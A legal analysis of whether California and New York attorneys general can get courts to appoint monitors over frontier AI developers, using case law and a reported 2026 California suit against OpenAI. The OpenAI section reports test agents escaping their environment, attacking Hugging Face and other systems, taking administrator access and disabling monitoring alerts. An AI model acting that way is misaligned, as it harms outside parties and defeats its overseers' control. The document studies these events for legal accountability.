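SB 53 gives judges no power to put an outsider inside an AI developer, but older California law might. The attorney general would most likely rely on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), whose modern form dates from 1933. The argument has four steps:

1. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, but provides only a penalty if it does not.
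2. The UCL lets the attorney general sue over any unlawful business practice, including one that a different statute forbids.
3. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *Section 17203* (2023), part of the UCL, a court may make the orders necessary to prevent such a practice, "including the appointment of a receiver".
4. A monitor intrudes less than a receiver, so a court that can appoint a receiver can also appoint a monitor.

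This argument probably establishes that a court has the power to order a monitor. Persuading a judge to use that power would be harder, because the order has to be necessary.

### What SB 53 leaves out

A developer would first argue that legislators deliberately chose not to authorize injunctions against a developer for violating its own framework. SB 53 does authorize injunctions against retaliation, and legislators had written a broader injunction clause in SB 1047. They also deleted a yearly audit from SB 53 in September 2025, and the developer would argue that a court-appointed monitor amounts to the same audit.

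The omission is weak evidence that legislators meant to take away a power courts already had, because the act preserves remedies under existing law. Unlike the whistleblower section, the penalty section has no clause of its own making its remedies cumulative, but the clause preserving existing remedies applies to the whole act.

The clause does not limit the remedies it preserves under "existing law" to conduct that was already unlawful before SB 53, such as fraud, though the developer might argue that it does. The UCL already covered any unlawful business practice when legislators passed SB 53, and a rule that general also covers prohibitions they create later.

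The deletion of the audit requirement also does little to support the developer's argument. The audit would have applied to every large developer, even those that had done nothing wrong, whereas a judge would impose a monitor on one company that had broken the law.

### How the UCL borrows from other statutes

A plaintiff who claims under the UCL that a business practice is unlawful borrows a rule from another statute and seeks the UCL's own remedies. Section 17206 also lets some local prosecutors seek penalties (California Legislature, 2021).

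| | SB 53, for a broken framework | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue for a penalty? | The attorney general | The attorney general, district attorneys, and some county and city attorneys |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation |
| Injunction | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Receiver | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Restitution (the return of money or property) | Not mentioned | Yes |
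| Damages | Not mentioned | No |

The UCL's maximum penalty, $2,500 per violation, is far smaller than SB 53's, but the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted a misleading statement to each of 10,000 customers separately, the maximum would be $25 million. People who lost money or property because of the practice can also sue, but only for an injunction or restitution.

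The leading case on borrowing is the California Supreme Court's *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.* (1998). A for-profit company accused Lucky, a supermarket chain, of selling cigarettes to children. The criminal statute that banned those sales left enforcement to public lawyers, and Lucky argued that a private company could not get around this by suing under the UCL.

The court let the suit proceed. It relied on section 17205, which makes the UCL's remedies cumulative with those of other laws "unless otherwise expressly provided", and it refused to treat an implied limit as an express one. In 2004, voters restricted private UCL suits to plaintiffs who have lost money or property, a requirement that would now apply to a plaintiff like Stop Youth Addiction but not to the attorney general.

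The California Supreme Court also pointed to section 17202 of the UCL. California courts generally may not issue an injunction to enforce a penalty or a criminal law, but section 17202 makes an exception for unfair competition. SB 53's reliance on penalties therefore does not by itself rule out an injunction under the UCL.

A year later, in *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.*, the California Supreme Court set the main limit on UCL suits. A plaintiff cannot use the UCL to attack conduct that another statute protects with a "safe harbor". Judges also may not override legislators who "considered a situation and concluded no action should lie". A developer would argue that legislators had considered what should happen when a developer violates its framework and concluded that a penalty was enough.

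But the court added that the other statute must bar the UCL suit or clearly permit the conduct. A statute does not bar a suit just by failing to provide for one. SB 53 forbids a large developer to depart from its framework, so it gives no safe harbor for doing so.

A later appellate ruling in favour of Apple slightly strengthens developers' safe-harbor argument. According to the law firm Severson, the court held that legislators' inaction on a long-standing exemption from antitrust law could itself create a safe harbor. But the plaintiff in that case claimed that Apple's rules on app purchases were unfair. A developer that broke its framework would face a claim that its conduct was unlawful, so the ruling would help it much less.

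The California Supreme Court's decision in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) would help the attorney general more. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue for damages under the Truth in Savings Act, which governs what banks tell depositors. Customers then sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) for breaches of the same disclosure rules. The court allowed the claim because Congress had kept a clause preserving consistent state laws. It gave no weight to a failed bill that would have restored the damages suits, since the bill was not evidence of Congress's view of state-law claims.

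SB 53's clause on existing remedies has a similar effect. *Rose* is an imperfect match because it concerned a federal statute and the preservation of state law. But the California Supreme Court explained there that a UCL plaintiff enforces the UCL itself and uses the other statute only to define what is unlawful. On that reasoning, the absence of a remedy from SB 53 does not limit the remedies available under the UCL.

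The developer's best precedent is probably a dispute over sales tax. The California Supreme Court (2014) held that customers of the retailer Target could not use consumer protection statutes to avoid the limits and procedures in the tax code. A developer could argue that SB 53's penalty is a similar limit. Legislators capped it at $1 million per violation, and a monitor could easily cost more.

The comparison is weaker on procedure. The tax code has its own system for resolving disputes over what is taxable, and a consumer suit would have bypassed it. SB 53 has no such system. The attorney general enforces it in court, where a UCL case would also begin.

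### What "only by the Attorney General" means

The word "only" in SB 53's penalty section restricts who may sue for a penalty. It does not make the penalty the sole remedy, though a developer could read it that way. California legislators write more plainly when they want to exclude other remedies. In *Stop Youth Addiction*, for example, the California Supreme Court cited a law on price labels whose remedies are "the exclusive remedies available to any person".

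In *State of California v. Altus Finance, S.A.* (2005), the California Supreme Court considered a statute that did give one official exclusive authority. The state insurance commissioner had taken over Executive Life, an insolvent insurer, and only the commissioner could sue on behalf of its policyholders and creditors. The attorney general sued anyway, alleging that a French bank had secretly acquired the insurer's business in violation of state and federal law.

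The court ruled that the attorney general could not seek restitution, because recovering money for policyholders was the commissioner's job. He could seek civil penalties, which punish unlawful conduct, and an injunction to protect the public from future violations, though not one that rearranged the defendants' dealings with policyholders.

The attorney general's exclusive authority over SB 53 penalties should not stop him from seeking an injunction to protect the public if another official's exclusive authority did not. The word "only" could be a bigger obstacle for a district attorney, who would be enforcing a duty whose penalty legislators had reserved for the attorney general. But a district attorney could answer that *Stop Youth Addiction* let a private company base its suit on a statute meant for public lawyers to enforce.

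### From a receiver to a monitor

Receivers and monitors differ in ways that weaken the comparison between them. A receiver usually looks after property for everyone with a claim to it and leaves when the job is finished, whereas a monitor might spend years reading a company's most sensitive research and reporting on it to the company's opponent in a lawsuit. A developer whose main assets are model weights and unpublished methods might rather have a receiver briefly control one of its bank accounts than accept a monitor.

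The attorney general does not need to show whether a monitor or a receiver is more intrusive, though. Section 17203 lets a court make "such orders or judgments" as may be necessary, and the word "including" introduces a receiver as one example. A judge could therefore appoint a monitor under the general words.

A developer might also point out that the UCL, unlike California's antitrust law, does not use the phrase "mandatory injunctions", meaning orders that require a company to do something. Section 16754.5 of the California Business and Professions Code (2019) expressly lets a court issue them to restore competition in antitrust cases brought by the attorney general. But section 17203 of the UCL lets a court appoint a receiver, which is more than a prohibition, so it must allow some orders that require action.

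The wording limits what a monitor could be asked to do, because the order must be necessary to prevent unfair competition or to return money or property. Checking that staff run the tests their company promised would serve the first purpose, but advising the company on which models to build would not.

### Misleading safety statements

The attorney general could avoid the dispute over borrowing by suing over what a developer told the public. Under the UCL, a practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive people, and the state does not have to prove intent to deceive. Section 17500 of the Business and Professions Code, the false advertising law, covers untrue or misleading statements made to sell goods or services, if the seller knew or should have known that they were misleading. Section 17535 gives courts the same power to appoint a receiver in false advertising cases as the UCL does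 in cases brought under it.

Attorneys general have long used these laws against companies that contest the suits. In *People v. Pacific Land Research Co.* (1977), the state accused a company of misleading land buyers and won a preliminary injunction. The company argued to the California Supreme Court that the state should have followed the rules for private class actions. The court disagreed because the main purpose of a suit like this by the state is to protect the public, even if some buyers also get their money back.

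SB 53's good-faith defence would probably not protect a developer from these claims, because it applies only to SB 53's own ban on misleading statements. The California Supreme Court observed in *Cel-Tech* that failing to make something unlawful is different from making it lawful. The First Amendment may protect some safety statements, particularly those that do not advertise a product.

A bigger difficulty is that the usual remedy for a misleading statement is a correction. To justify a monitor, the attorney general would have to show that the public could not rely on the company's next statement either. Evidence that executives had repeatedly announced tests without checking whether anyone had run them might be enough.

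### Public nuisance and the lead-paint case

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as public health or safety. Courts can order those responsible to abate it, which means removing the danger. California is asking for such an order in its pending lawsuit against OpenAI.

The main modern example is a lead paint suit brought on behalf of residents of ten California cities and counties. According to the California Court of Appeal, the trial court ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to abate the danger from lead paint inside homes. Severson reports that these companies or their predecessors had promoted the paint for interiors well after they must have known it could kill children.

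In 2017 the appeals court upheld much of the judgment, according to Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017). It held that a court could find a public nuisance even though no statute or regulation had declared interior lead paint unlawful. It limited the fund to homes built before 1951, because the evidence did not connect the companies' promotion to later homes, and it ordered a hearing to choose a suitable receiver. The California Supreme Court declined to review the case in February 2018, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018), which had urged the court to take it.

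The case is a useful model of abatement under outside supervision, but a receiver who manages a clean-up fund does not monitor work inside a paint company's laboratory. To get a monitor this way, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the developer's testing practices were themselves the danger. That is easier if the developer's systems have already attacked other people's computers. Without an actual injury, the state would need evidence that harm was likely, not merely possible.

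### Agreed monitors and contested receivers

The best-known monitor obtained by California's attorney general came from a settlement. In 2018 the state sued Sutter Health, the largest health system in Northern California, alleging that its practices raised the price of care. According to CBS News' *Health System Pays $575 Million To Settle Anti-Trust Lawsuit*, the attorney general had asked for an injunction but no damages. Sutter settled days before the trial. JD Supra described Sutter's acceptance of a court-approved monitor as the first of its kind.

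The monitor's term is ten years and can be renewed once for three years. KFF Health News' *Calif. Giant Sutter Health To Pay $575M To Settle Closely Watched Case* identified the monitor as Jesse Caplan of Affiliated Monitors, a Boston firm, and quoted Sutter's lawyer as saying that both sides chose him. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Final Approval* confirms that Sutter also had to pay $575 million and follow certain practices to restore competition.

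Sutter agreed to a monitor, so no judge had to decide whether the state could have forced one on it. A developer could also point out that an antitrust court has express power to issue mandatory injunctions. The case does show that a company facing trial may accept a decade of outside supervision, even when the state is not asking for damages.

The judgment in the California Attorney General's consumer protection case *People v. Adir* (2021) contains a permanent injunction against the retailer Curacao and provides for a "Compliance Monitor" retained by the company. Its definitions cover ordinary sales practices, such as bundled products and automatic renewals. If Curacao consented to the judgment, it offers weaker support for imposing a monitor on an unwilling developer, because a judge who approves agreed terms need not decide what the UCL would allow without agreement.

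California also joined the National Mortgage Settlement, in which large banks accepted new standards for servicing home loans. The settlement monitor's term was three and a half years, according to *Compliance Monitoring and State Attorney General Investigations*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General.

The attorney general could cite *City and County of San Francisco v. Daley* (1993) as precedent for imposing an outsider over an owner's objection. A trial judge had appointed a receiver to bring Gertrude Daley's property into compliance with San Francisco's municipal code, and the California Court of Appeal rejected her argument that the judge had no authority to do so. But the city did not sue under the UCL, and fixing a property is much simpler than supervising AI research. The attorney general would have to combine *Daley*, where the owner objected to a receiver, with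 cases like Sutter's, where the company agreed to a monitor.

### When a judge would refuse

Since 1992 the UCL has covered a business that "has engaged" in unfair competition, so the state can sue after the conduct has stopped. But because an injunction is meant to prevent future violations, California judges normally refuse one unless the violation is reasonably likely to happen again. To show that it is, the attorney general would look for evidence that senior managers knew about the breach or hid it, or that the company had done the same thing before.

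A developer can weaken this evidence by correcting the problem, for example by running the missing test, publishing the result and giving its safety committee the power to stop a launch. A judge would give these reforms more weight if the developer made them before the state began investigating. Reforms adopted shortly before trial are easier to doubt, especially if managers could reverse them soon afterwards.

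The order also has to fit the violation. If a company failed to run one kind of test, a judge could much more easily justify a monitor who reviews testing before each release than one who attends board meetings and reads every employee's messages. The monitor's term should end when the risk of another breach has fallen, which might take only two model releases.

A monitor's fees are only part of the burden on a developer. Staff have to find documents and answer questions, launches may take longer, and each additional person with access to dangerous test results is a security risk. A judge would therefore ask whether a less burdensome order would work. For example, the judge could require a senior executive to swear before each launch that staff have run every promised test, with contempt proceedings if the statement is false.

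### The skipped test in a California court

The attorney general could add a UCL claim to the SB 53 penalty suit against the hypothetical company, treating the company's violation of its framework as the unlawful act. The claim could rest on a single launch because legislators added the word "act" to the UCL in 1992, overriding a court ruling that a "practice" required more than one transaction.

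The attorney general would also have a reasonable deception claim. When the company released the model, its website still carried a framework promising to run the test before any new frontier model came out. That promise became misleading once managers decided to ignore it, and it is a clearer basis for a claim than the omission in the transparency report. The company could reply that a framework is a legal filing and that customers do not choose a model by reading it. That argument would help more under the false advertising law than under the UCL, which is not limited to advertisements.

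Public nuisance would be the weakest claim, because nobody has been hurt and nobody knows whether the model would pass the test. If someone later ran the test and the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, the claim would be much stronger.

What a judge ordered would probably depend on how the company behaved after the release:

| Position when the judge decides | Likely order |
|---|---|
| The company still has not run the test | Run it, give the committee the result, and perhaps suspend access in the meantime |
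| The company has run the test, the model passed, and managers have changed the launch procedure | A penalty, and possibly no injunction |
| Evidence shows that managers skipped tests for other models or hid the omission | An injunction with sworn statements before each launch, and possibly a monitor |
| The company breaks that injunction | Contempt penalties, and quite likely a monitor |

On the facts given, the attorney general would probably get an order about the missing test but not a monitor, because the company has no earlier violations. The best argument for a monitor is that managers knowingly skipped a test to save three weeks and will face the same temptation at the next launch.

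The company would probably not defeat the request on cost alone. If the monitor's team charged $4 million a year, the fee would be 0.08% of the company's $5 billion revenue. But it would also be four times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, and the company would argue that a judge should not make a first breach so much more expensive than the legislature did.

The attorney general might still obtain a monitor by agreement. A trial would put the company's internal messages about the skipped test on the public record, so executives might prefer a monitor they had helped choose to a trial.

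## California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over how it tests its models. *People v. OpenAI* appears to be the first case in which a state has asked a court to change how a frontier developer builds and tests its systems. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that no other US state seemed to have sued over the July break-in. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office, for example, also seeks equitable relief, but over a product that consumers already use, whereas California's suit mainly concerns experimental models that no customer had used.

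### The break-in and the related incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. According to KQED, the company had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Agents running on the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

According to the state's figures in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They took roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds, so a human reviewer could hardly have followed the attack without automated help.

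Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General treats this as evidence of poor monitoring, and alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. The state accuses OpenAI of *knowingly* developing models without adequate safeguards, an accusation that would be much stronger if staff saw the signs and carried on than if they never noticed them.

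The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. Other agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, but the 80 are times OpenAI admitted losing control of agents during testing, not attacks on outsiders. Cheng (2026) wrote in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* that the Hugging Face attack did no serious damage. The state's case therefore depends more on the risk of future harm than on the harm so far.

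### The investigation and the fight over documents

Other states acted before California. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September. The office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed it on 1 October.

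Less than seven weeks later, the state sued, alleging that OpenAI had "failed to substantially comply". According to the California Attorney General, the company sent little more than public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will keep sharing information.

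Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI told the state about the 80 losses of control, which was a damaging admission, but a total is much less useful to investigators than the records behind it. The company may have had good reasons to withhold some records, such as trade secrets, legal advice or unrepaired weaknesses in other organizations' systems. A judge can protect such material by limiting who sees it, so these reasons would not justify withholding everything.

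The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get information. Unless the judge dismisses the case early, Bonta's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and the judge can punish OpenAI for refusing. The state could learn much about OpenAI's testing even if it never wins an injunction.

### The two legal grounds

California sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorized public officials abate a public nuisance. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's technology may be new but California's laws against deception and public harm are not.

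The state's clearest argument under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is that OpenAI misled people. OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous, robust monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

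Breaking an internal policy is not normally illegal, but it can make a public statement about that policy misleading. This argument also avoids the dispute over whether the Preparedness Framework counts as OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53. Officials had already decided that SB 53's incident-reporting rules did not cover the break-in.

OpenAI could argue that "robust" is a matter of opinion, but "continuous" is easier to check because logs should show whether a person or an automated system was monitoring the agents during the weeks in question.

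The state also argues that the testing was unlawful regardless of what OpenAI had said about it. It complains that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards from models during experiments. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a developer often has to remove safeguards to find out what a model could do if a criminal got around them. If a judge banned the practice, OpenAI would know less about its own models. The state has a better argument about the test environment and monitoring, because a model without safeguards needs stronger containment.

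OpenAI could argue against the public nuisance claim that an attack on Hugging Face harmed one private company, which can sue on its own, not the whole community. The state argues that the same testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The attacks on other organizations support the state's argument, although a judge in San Francisco may give less weight to harm to foreign governments.

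The lead-paint case helps the state as precedent because the companies had promoted a product they knew to be dangerous. But the paint was already in people's homes and would have remained dangerous even if the companies had done nothing more. OpenAI's testing is dangerous only while the company keeps running tests without adequate controls, so the state must show that it is still doing so.

OpenAI might also argue that it did not choose the target, because its agents acted against its wishes. Bonta anticipated this argument at his press conference, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He is probably right that the agents' independence is a poor defence. A company that keeps a dangerous animal cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the animal got out on its own, and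 OpenAI had given these agents the task of hacking.

### What the state wants the court to order

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Together with the complaint's title page and Headwaters Wire's account, that gives five kinds of relief:

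| Relief sought | What it could mean for OpenAI | What the two sides would probably dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Abatement | Removing the danger its testing poses to other people's computers | Whether the danger remains after OpenAI's changes |
| Injunction | Rules on containment and monitoring for future tests | Whether a judge can write rules clear enough to enforce |
| Civil penalties | $2,500 per violation from each defendant | What counts as one violation |
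| Surrender of profits | Paying over what it earned from the practices | Which profits came from testing unreleased models |
| Other equitable relief | Further orders, possibly including a monitor | Whether a less burdensome order would be enough |

The penalties could be trivial or substantial, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Counting each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, also for each defendant, would make the total $88 million. The second method seems hard to justify, because the state is complaining about how OpenAI ran its tests, and the agents' actions were a result of that. Counting every customer who received a misleading statement could produce a much larger figure.

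The injunction matters more. Neither Boone nor Headwaters Wire mentions a request for an independent monitor or a claim under SB 53. "Other equitable relief" could still include a monitor, and the state's allegations would support one better than the skipped-test example does. The state alleges that OpenAI failed repeatedly, that the victim of an attack noticed it before OpenAI did, and that the company will not disclose all its incidents. If the state proves this, a judge could reasonably doubt that sworn statements from executives would be enough, since executives cannot report an escape their staff missed.

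A judge reluctant to appoint a monitor could start with a narrower order. It might require OpenAI to keep complete logs of high-risk tests, watch the tests continuously, and tell the state within a fixed time if agents reached an outside system.

Lansing compares the lawsuit with California's treatment of Waymo, the driverless-car company. In November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's cars off freeways with immediate effect after a series of traffic violations. No California agency has similar power over frontier models, so Bonta has to persuade a judge first.

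### OpenAI's answer

In OpenAI's public response, Pusateri said that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that since the break-in, the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions or goals.

The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If no developer has a reliable way to monitor or restrain models under test, OpenAI can argue that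 its conduct was reasonable and that a judge should not order it to do something no one knows how to do.

But a bad practice can be unlawful even if competitors share it, and pointing to competitors does not help OpenAI against the deception claim. It may help the state, because a problem that every lab had identified was easier to foresee. On the day of the subpoena, Bonta told a business conference that his office was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic.

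OpenAI's reforms are a better defence, particularly against an injunction, because they may make another violation less likely. Publishing independent reports also makes it harder to portray the company as secretive. However, in early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. According to Boone, Bonta cites both in the lawsuit. Using a company's own disclosures against it is awkward, but the two reports suggest that the July reforms had not solved the problem.

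In his weekly newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December.

### If the state wins, loses or settles

If the state won an injunction, it would show that general laws can apply to a model before its release and that a judge is willing to set conditions on how a developer tests one. Other developers in California would have to take a trial court's injunction seriously, but only a published ruling on appeal would bind other judges.

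The effect of a state win would also depend on its legal ground. If the state won only on deception, developers could reduce their exposure by promising less about their testing. SB 53 already has this weakness. A public nuisance ruling would apply regardless of what a company had promised. The deception ruling would be more relevant to the hypothetical company that skipped its biological weapons test.

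California could lose because a judge decides that testing unreleased models does not interfere with any public right, which would weaken nuisance claims against other developers but leave the UCL available. The state might also fail to prove what OpenAI knew, or the judge might impose penalties but refuse an injunction because the company had fixed its procedures. Neither of these last two outcomes would show that courts lack the power to supervise a developer. Unless the state relies on SB 53, the court will not decide whether breaking a framework under that act is enough for a UCL injunction.

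A settlement would create no precedent, but it may be the quickest way to get a monitor into OpenAI, as it was at Sutter Health. Bonta has bargained with OpenAI before. When the company restructured in October 2025, he announced that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He sued less than 13 months later. A judge could do little to enforce a promise that general in a consent judgment. It would be much easier to enforce a term letting an outside expert inspect the test environment and read the monitoring logs every month.

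## The New York attorney general and court-appointed monitors

New York has a closer precedent than California for imposing a monitor on an unwilling company. In November 2022 a Manhattan judge approved one for the Trump Organization, Donald Trump's property business, eleven months before the trial began. The attorney general had sued under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, a 1956 statute against repeated or persistent fraud and illegality in business. Her office's new AI unit could try using the same statute against a developer that broke its own framework, since the RAISE Act itself provides only for penalties.

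### What section 63(12) covers

A New York statute lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a company's repeated or persistent fraud or illegality and to order restitution and damages. The court can grant as much of the requested relief as it "may deem proper" (statute quoted in full in Moulton 2025, *People v Trump*, the lead opinion in the Trump Organization's appeal). The statute does not mention monitors, and unlike California's Unfair Competition Law, it does not mention receivers either.

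The statute defines "repeated" and "persistent" more broadly than their ordinary meanings. Repeated acts include the repetition of any separate and distinct fraudulent or illegal act, and "conduct which affects more than one person". On a literal reading, a single act therefore counts as repeated if it affects two people. Persistent fraud or illegality includes continuing any fraudulent or illegal act.

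Fraud is easier to prove under section 63(12) than in an ordinary lawsuit, where the victim must show that the defendant meant to deceive and that the victim reasonably relied on the lie. The attorney general needs to show only that a statement had the capacity or tendency to deceive, or created an atmosphere conducive to fraud. Moulton would require proof that this is more likely than not, the usual civil standard. Section 63(12) also defines fraud to include concealment, suppression and false promises. This matters because the RAISE Act bans only false or misleading statements, and a developer might argue that failing to mention a skipped test is neither.

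The attorney general can prove illegality by showing that the company broke another statute. In the civil case against Trump, the state relied on criminal laws on false business records, false financial statements and insurance fraud, which required it to prove intent to defraud. The RAISE Act's duty to follow a framework has no such requirement, so a claim based on it would need only the framework and evidence that the developer had departed from it.

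The law has a wide reach. *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024) lists nursing homes and debt relief companies among the statute's recent targets, along with businesses that have little to do with consumers.

### The monitor at the Trump Organization

The attorney general, Letitia James, accused the Trump Organization of inflating the value of Donald Trump's assets in yearly financial statements given to banks and insurers. Her office reviewed millions of pages and interviewed more than 65 witnesses before suing in September 2022. Less than a month later, she asked for a preliminary injunction and a monitor. Justice Arthur Engoron granted both on 3 November, and Barbara Jones, a retired federal judge, became the monitor.

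The narrow injunction barred the company from selling or transferring non-cash assets without telling the court and the attorney general, and the monitor's job was to ensure that it complied. In September 2023, Engoron ruled that the company had committed fraud, and he kept the monitor in place to oversee its financial reporting, its valuations and what it told lenders, insurers and tax authorities.

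Jones reported that the company lacked sufficient internal controls over its financial reporting. Engoron relied on this in February 2024, when he decided after the trial that the defendants were likely to break the law again. He also found that violations had continued after Jones became monitor. He extended her term by three years, gave her more authority, and ordered the company to pay for the monitoring and hire an independent director of compliance. He barred Trump and others from running New York companies for set periods, and ordered the defendants to give up $363.9 million in profits, or $464.6 million with interest.

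In August 2025 the Appellate Division, New York's mid-level appeals court, threw out the whole payment and upheld the monitor. Moulton considered the payment an excessive fine under the US Constitution, partly because the state had not separated profits caused by fraud from profits the company would have made anyway. He wrote of monitoring that "its intrusiveness is its strength", and that it might change the defendants' behaviour more effectively than a single penalty.

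The ruling is weaker authority for monitors than its result suggests. Only two of the five judges, including its author, supported that opinion. Two others wanted a new trial and did not consider whether the monitor was justified. They joined the result so that the case could go to the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, according to NYSBA (2025), the state bar association's digest of appeals. The fifth judge would have dismissed the case. Four of the five agreed that section 63(12) allowed the attorney general to bring it.

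No appeals court has ruled on the appointment of a monitor before trial, the step that would matter most to an AI developer, because the defendants did not appeal the November 2022 order. A developer might replace the disputed model several times before a trial, so a monitor appointed within weeks of the lawsuit would be much more useful than one appointed after trial. James got her monitor that quickly only after an investigation that had lasted more than two years.

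Both sides have appealed to the Court of Appeals. Trump wants the remaining orders overturned, according to the Associated Press' *Trump asks court to toss remaining civil fraud penalties* (2025), and James wants the payment restored. The Washington Examiner's *Trump seeks to wipe away entire New York civil fraud judgement* (2026) reports that Trump's lawyers filed a brief in April 2026 asking the court to dismiss the entire case. The brief cites a statement by Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer and a key witness, that he had felt "compelled and coerced" to give the testimony James wanted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Appeals Civil Fraud Ruling, Cites His Ex-Lawyer Cohen* (2026). The Court of Appeals had issued no publicly reported decision by early December 2026.

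How much a Trump victory would help AI developers depends on the court's reasoning. A ruling that Cohen's testimony was unreliable would not affect them. A ruling that section 63(12) does not cover private deals between sophisticated parties would help them only slightly, because developers publish their frameworks to show how they protect the public from catastrophe. They would gain most from a ruling that courts may not impose monitors under the statute.

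### Why the National Rifle Association avoided a monitor

In July 2024 another Manhattan judge, Joel Cohen, refused James's request for a monitor at the National Rifle Association, the gun rights group. A jury had found the group's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, responsible for misspending $5.4 million of its money.

Cohen said a monitor would be "time-consuming, disruptive" and expensive without matching benefits (NPR, *New York judge issues 10-year ban to former NRA head Wayne LaPierre*, 2024). He also feared "long, awkward and potentially speech-chilling government involvement in a political organization" (Scharf, *NRA Avoids Compliance Monitor In NY AG Case*, 2024).

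The NRA had begun to change, which helped its case. LaPierre had resigned, and the group had elected a new chief executive in May. Cohen thought the group was serious about reform but was not fully convinced. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Judge lets NRA keep its independence but pushes for reforms*, he asked in court what would keep it from returning to its old practices once the case was over. He told the two sides to negotiate reforms and kept the option of acting himself if they failed.

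His final judgment, in December 2024, ordered 13 of the governance reforms James had sought and rejected seven, Insurance Journal (2024) reports. It removed long-serving members from the audit committee. It also required the NRA to hire a court-approved consultant, according to the ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*. The consultant's job was to advise the NRA on complying with the judgment, not to oversee its finances.

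The case does not decide what section 63(12) allows, because the claims against LaPierre rested on New York's not-for-profit corporation law, which gives the state special authority over groups like the NRA. But judges have wide discretion over injunctions under either law, so an AI developer could still cite Cohen's reasons about cost and disruption. His concern about speech would help a developer less. A developer may publish research and lobby legislators, but it mainly sells a product, and a monitor who checked safety tests would not need to read its political correspondence.

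A later ruling in the NRA litigation favours the state. LaPierre argued on appeal that his resignation had made a ban on his return unnecessary. The Appellate Division, First Department, rejected this in *People v National Rifle Assn. of Am., Inc* (2026) because a defendant who stops voluntarily is "free to return to his old ways". A developer that ran a missing test only after the attorney general sued could expect a similar argument to fail, although the judge would still count the late test in its favour when choosing a remedy.

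### Whether one skipped test is "repeated" illegality

The company in the skipped-test example clearly broke the RAISE Act by releasing a model without the biological weapons test it had promised in its framework. To use section 63(12), the attorney general must also show that the illegality was repeated or persistent.

The attorney general could rely on the words "conduct which affects more than one person", since many New Yorkers bought access to the model. The company would answer that skipping an internal test affected nobody, because nobody was hurt and the model may be safe. That is a fair reading of "affects", but the state would reply that every customer received a product that had not been through the checks the company had promised.

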